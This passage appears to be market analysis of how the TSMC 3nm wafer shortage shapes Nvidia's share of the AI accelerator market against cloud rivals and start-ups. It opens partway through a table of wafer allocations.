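|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 80,000 | 120,000 | 110,000 |
| Competitors | 20,000 | 80,000 | 45,000 |
| Competitors' share | 20% | 40% | 29% |

The competitors more than double their supply and gain market share, but the shortage still protects Nvidia. Measuring the effect would require knowing how many wafers each company would have bought if TSMC could have supplied everyone.

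Nvidia's lead would also be smaller if measured in accelerators instead of wafers. SemiAnalysis estimates that a wafer yields about 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs. If Nvidia had 70 percent of 3nm output and its competitors used their 16 percent to make only TPUs, the competitors would produce about 35 percent of the accelerators, though a TPU v7 probably does less work than a Rubin. The 3nm figures also leave out the main computing chips in AMD's newest accelerators, which are made on 2nm.

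The shortage helps Nvidia's competitors in one way, because buyers who can't get all the Nvidia chips they want are more willing to adapt their software to a different accelerator. If Nvidia had plenty of wafers, it could supply those buyers itself, and its gross margin of more than 70 percent would let it cut prices sharply to keep them. It has little reason to cut prices during a shortage.

The cloud companies are also better able than most companies to get through the shortage. They have finished designs and enough money to make large commitments, and Google can work through Broadcom. A new company has none of these advantages, and TSMC reportedly stopped taking new 3nm projects in January. The shortage therefore probably protects Nvidia from new companies more than from Google or Amazon. This is hard to confirm because a start-up that never gets its first wafers has no sales figures.

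The new 3nm fabs due in 2027 and 2028 should provide a better test. If competitors' share of accelerators rises much faster once wafers are easier to get, the shortage was probably holding them back. If Nvidia keeps its share, its lead probably owes more to its products than to its priority at TSMC.
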